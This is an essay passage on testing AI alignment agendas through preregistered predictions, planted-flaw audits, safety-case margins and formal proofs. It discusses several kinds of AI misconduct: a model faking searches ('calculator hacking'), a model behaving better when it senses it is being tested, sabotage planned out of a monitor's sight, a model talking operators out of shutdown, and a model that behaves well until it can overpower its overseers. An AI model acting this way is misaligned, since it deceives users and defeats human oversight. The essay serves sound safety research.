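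OpenAI has published data that allow something close to medicine's trial-level test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared four successive GPT-5 models. For nine kinds of forbidden content, they had both a benchmark score and the rate in real ChatGPT conversations. The benchmark consists of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison therefore shows whether a change in the score from one model to the next predicted the change in real use:

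| Change of model | Content | Failures on the benchmark | Rate in use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Hate | 15.9% to 2.1% | 38.0 to 17.8 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 6.6% to 3.9% | 53.0 to 88.7 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Violent wrongdoing | 1.8% to 4.1% | 35.2 to 19.7 |

The benchmark correctly predicted the direction of change in 16 of 27 comparisons. In the 13 cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right 7 times, about what guessing would achieve. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed the benchmark, so it could not predict a change in either direction. Without those, it was right 7 times out of 10, which is still a poor record for a surrogate.

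Alignment researchers could make this check routine. With each model release, developers could publish how much each safety score changed and how much the behaviour it is supposed to predict changed. After several releases, researchers would know which benchmarks to drop. This would work only for misbehaviour that is common enough to measure, so it couldn't show whether a score predicts a catastrophe that has never happened.

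### What a proof settles

Some alignment researchers instead try to prove that a certain kind of system would be safe. Computers can now check many such proofs. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model found the arguments and then wrote each in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. Researchers have started to use the same approach for interpretability. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), an AI agent took about nine and a half hours to derive several theorems about attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different words. Lean then checked them. The theorems establish what attention can compute, but researchers still have to study a trained model to learn what it actually computes.

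Checking a proof also depends on the checker's software. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that Lean's developers recently fixed several bugs that AI had helped to find, including one that an OpenAI agent had used to prove a contradiction. Even a perfect checker would rely on its axioms being consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies those axioms cannot prove. Few people doubt Lean's axioms, so their consistency matters much less in practice than whether the theorem describes the real system.

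Suppose a researcher proves that an AI will never resist shutdown, and defines "resist" as disabling the off switch. Even if the proof is flawless, the AI might still talk its operators out of using the switch. *Lean Atlas* (2026) uses the term "semantic hallucination" for a formal statement that passes the checker but doesn't mean what its author intended. According to *AIProver* (2026), no program can decide in every case whether a formal statement matches the original, so a person has to judge. *Lean Atlas* includes a tool that makes this easier by listing only the definitions that can change a theorem's meaning, but the tool helps a reader compare the theorem with what its author intended, not with an AI system.

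*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) shows where the difficulty ends up. It considers giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down, and putting the button where the AI can reach it only by breaking out of an inner sandbox. If the AI presses the button, its developers learn that it has a dangerous ability while an outer barrier still contains it. An informal theorem then states that they will never create a dangerous AI, on four assumptions:

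- they anticipated every dangerous ability when they built the inner sandbox;
- abilities do not jump so far between models that the warning comes too late;
- the AI really does pursue shutdown, and presses the button as soon as it can;
- people stop building stronger AI once it has done so.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions, so people disagree almost entirely about the assumptions. The third assumption comes close to assuming that the alignment problem is solved for this one goal. The theorem is still useful because critics can see exactly which claims to attack, as they can with the uniqueness proofs in string theory.

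Proof is useful for exposing contradictions and hidden assumptions in an alignment agenda. It can show that a proposal fails even in an idealised case, which would save years of work. It can't confirm that a proposal works on a real system, because nobody has an experimentally confirmed theory of trained models like the one physicists used to predict the Higgs boson.

### Registering predictions about models

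Williams and colleagues also did what the earthquake forecasters do, on a small scale. In March 2026 they preregistered predictions of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 different ways, to be scored on conversations from 7 to 21 days after its release. They made the predictions by taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing the last reply and having GPT-5.4 write a new one. Another model then counted the misbehaviour. Because the conversations were real, they gave GPT-5.4 few signs that it was being tested.

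Their main hypothesis, that this would be more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model, failed. The method did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and there were 35.2. The method was more useful when behaviour changed substantially, beating the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

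The public record also lets readers follow the corrections. After the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results, the team improved the method and registered new predictions. These appeared slightly better than the no-change forecast. Then the team found that it had copied one of the previous model's rates as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured its own method. With the error corrected, the new predictions were slightly worse than the no-change forecast.

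OpenAI made these predictions, held the data and ran the software that scored them, so the test was less independent than CSEP's. Outsiders could do part of this testing for AI without a company's private data. When Williams and colleagues predicted from a public collection of old chats instead, they were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with about 1.8 with recent private data.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, audit or attempt to break its main result. This was a pilot study that Navaie coded alone, and ten papers is a very small sample, but such outside checks can hardly be common at present. Navaie proposes that researchers preregister their hypotheses and commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety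 claim.

AI conferences and journals do not require preregistration, according to *Reproducibility* (2025). *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) suggests requiring authors, as a modest first step, to disclose whether they preregistered a study and, if not, to explain why. Reviewers would also ask how many models and prompts the authors had tried.

A registry is probably the best practice for claims about how the next model will behave, because those claims can be checked within weeks. Its main weakness is that rare failures can go unnoticed. With about 700,000 conversations, OpenAI could expect to notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least once in about 35,000 replies. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

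### Rivals who agree on a test

An adversarial collaboration needs a question that can be answered soon and on which the two sides predict different results. The 2023 project on AI risk struggled because there were few such questions about catastrophe by 2100. Narrower disputes are more promising. For example, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reportedly disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training has improved or because they recognise more often that they are being tested.

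They could settle much of this together. Researchers can already weaken a model's awareness that it is being tested by altering its internal activity. After this change, the model should misbehave more if awareness explains the improvement, and should still behave well if better training does. The change can also disrupt the model's behaviour in other ways, so the researchers would need to compare its effect with that of a random change of the same size. Each side would register how much more misbehaviour it expected, and a neutral team would run the test.

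The participants would probably still explain away a bad result, but others could learn from it if each side had said beforehand how much its wider view depended on the prediction. The method can't help where both sides share a mistaken assumption, or where they agree about today's models and disagree only about future ones.

### Planted flaws in ordinary audits

Planting flaws in models is the best way to test agendas that aim to find hidden problems, because developers can then count how many of the planted flaws the auditors missed. Developers should secretly include the flawed models in ordinary audits, along with some models that have no planted flaw, and should plant the flaws in several ways.

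A high success rate would only show that auditors can find flaws resembling the planted ones. A low rate would be more informative, because if auditors can't find flaws their own colleagues planted, a developer should not take much comfort from an audit that finds nothing. Planted flaws are of little use for testing agendas that aim to prevent misalignment rather than detect it. To test those, researchers have to train models with and without the method and measure the difference.

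### Margins and safety cases

Navaie wants alignment researchers to organise their evidence as a step-by-step safety case rather than as benchmark scores. The practice comes from industries such as aviation, where engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't think alignment researchers can calculate a figure like that, because they have no record of past failures to count, AI systems keep changing, and nobody can list all the ways those systems might fail.

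Testing alone also would not show whether an alignment agenda works. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 10 million conversations, a developer would need about 30 million conversations in a row without a failure. The model would also have to behave the same way when nobody was testing it.

The weapons laboratories' method of comparing margins with uncertainties can still help with individual steps. Suppose a safety case argues that a model cannot plan sabotage without writing the plan down, where a monitor would read it, and suppose such a plan would take a skilled person 60 minutes of thought. Without writing, earlier models could solve only problems that take a skilled person up to about 6 minutes, which leaves a tenfold margin. GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that take 40 minutes, which cuts the margin to 1.5. If the 60-minute estimate could be off by a factor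 of two, there is no margin left.

This calculation is crude, since skill at mathematics problems is not the same as skill at sabotage, but it would have shown the developer that one argument for safety was weakening. The calculation is useful only if the developer has stated its required margin in advance, which the weapons laboratories had not done.

Like the weapons laboratories' assessments, a safety case can miss failures that nobody has listed. Developers could count past surprises, as JASON proposed. Williams and colleagues know of one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, calculator hacking, across the four GPT-5 releases they studied. That is too little data for a reliable rate, but it gives little support to an argument that assumes there will be no surprises. A safety case is therefore most useful for tracking known dangers in a model that closely resembles its predecessors.

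### A sample registry entry

An agenda usually depends on several assumptions, and others can test them only if its researchers write them down. Some people in the field have asked for exactly this, and for critics whose job is to attack the assumptions rather than extend the work. A registry entry could include both. The following one is an illustration with invented numbers, for the agenda of reading individual neurons to catch hidden flaws:

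| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Auditors who can read a model's neurons will find hidden flaws that they would otherwise miss |
| Assumptions | The descriptions of neurons are accurate; planted flaws resemble natural ones; the tools will still work on more capable models |
| Test | An outside team prepares 60 models and plants a flaw in 40 of them. AI agents audit every model twice with the same time limit, starting afresh each time: once with the best existing tools, and once with neuron tools as well |
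| Measure | Extra flaws found with the neuron tools, with no increase in false alarms on the other 20 models |
| Dates | Tools and rules fixed by 1 March 2027; results published by 1 September 2027 |
| Failing result | Fewer than two extra flaws, or more false alarms |
| Scorer | The outside team, which publishes the result either way |

Before the test, the researchers also register how likely each result would be if the agenda were sound, meaning that it will eventually help to catch a deceptive model, and how likely if it were not:

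| Result | Chance if sound | Chance if unsound | Effect on the odds | Probability that it is sound, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six or more extra flaws | 50% | 10% | Multiplied by 5 | 83% |
| Two to five extra flaws | 30% | 30% | None | 50% |
| Failing result | 20% | 60% | Divided by 3 | 25% |

Critics would register their own percentages. If the two sides differ, readers can see how much of the later argument comes from the result and how much from each side's expectations. The middle row keeps either side from claiming a small gain as a victory. Researchers learned from sparse autoencoders that the comparison with the best existing tools is essential.

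### Will results on today's models carry over?

All this evidence would come from models that cannot defeat their overseers. Critics can reasonably object that success on them says little about models that can, and the sample entry shows how much damage this does. Suppose there is some chance that the result does not carry over, in which case each outcome is equally likely whether the agenda is sound or not:

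| Chance that the result carries over | Probability that the agenda is sound after six or more extra flaws | After a failing result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 25% |
| 50% | 67% | 38% |
| 10% | 53% | 48% |

In the last row, a clear success is no stronger evidence that an agenda is sound than passing the lax review at the start, which approved 80% of unsound agendas.

Researchers can partly measure whether alignment methods keep working on new models. They can repeat the same test on each new generation, and predict before each release whether the method will still work. After several generations they would have a record of how often methods carry over and which kinds stop working. That record would also limit how confident they could be about later models. A method with a 90% chance of carrying over to each new generation has only a 59% chance of carrying over five times in a row.

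Funders can act on bad results sooner than on good ones, because a method that can't catch a clumsy saboteur today is unlikely to catch a skilled one later. Some methods are exceptions because they need capable models to work at all. For example, researchers could not properly test AI debate when its inventors proposed it in 2018. Researchers working on such a method should register in advance what a model must be able to do before a failure counts against the method.

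The reply does not cover the final step, to a model that could win a conflict with its overseers. A model that behaved well only until it could win might produce the same long record of successful predictions. Weapons designers limit a similar risk by keeping new warheads close to the ones they tested. AI developers could also move in smaller steps and repeat the registered tests at each one. If they skip several steps, they will rely on a method that nobody has checked on a similar model.
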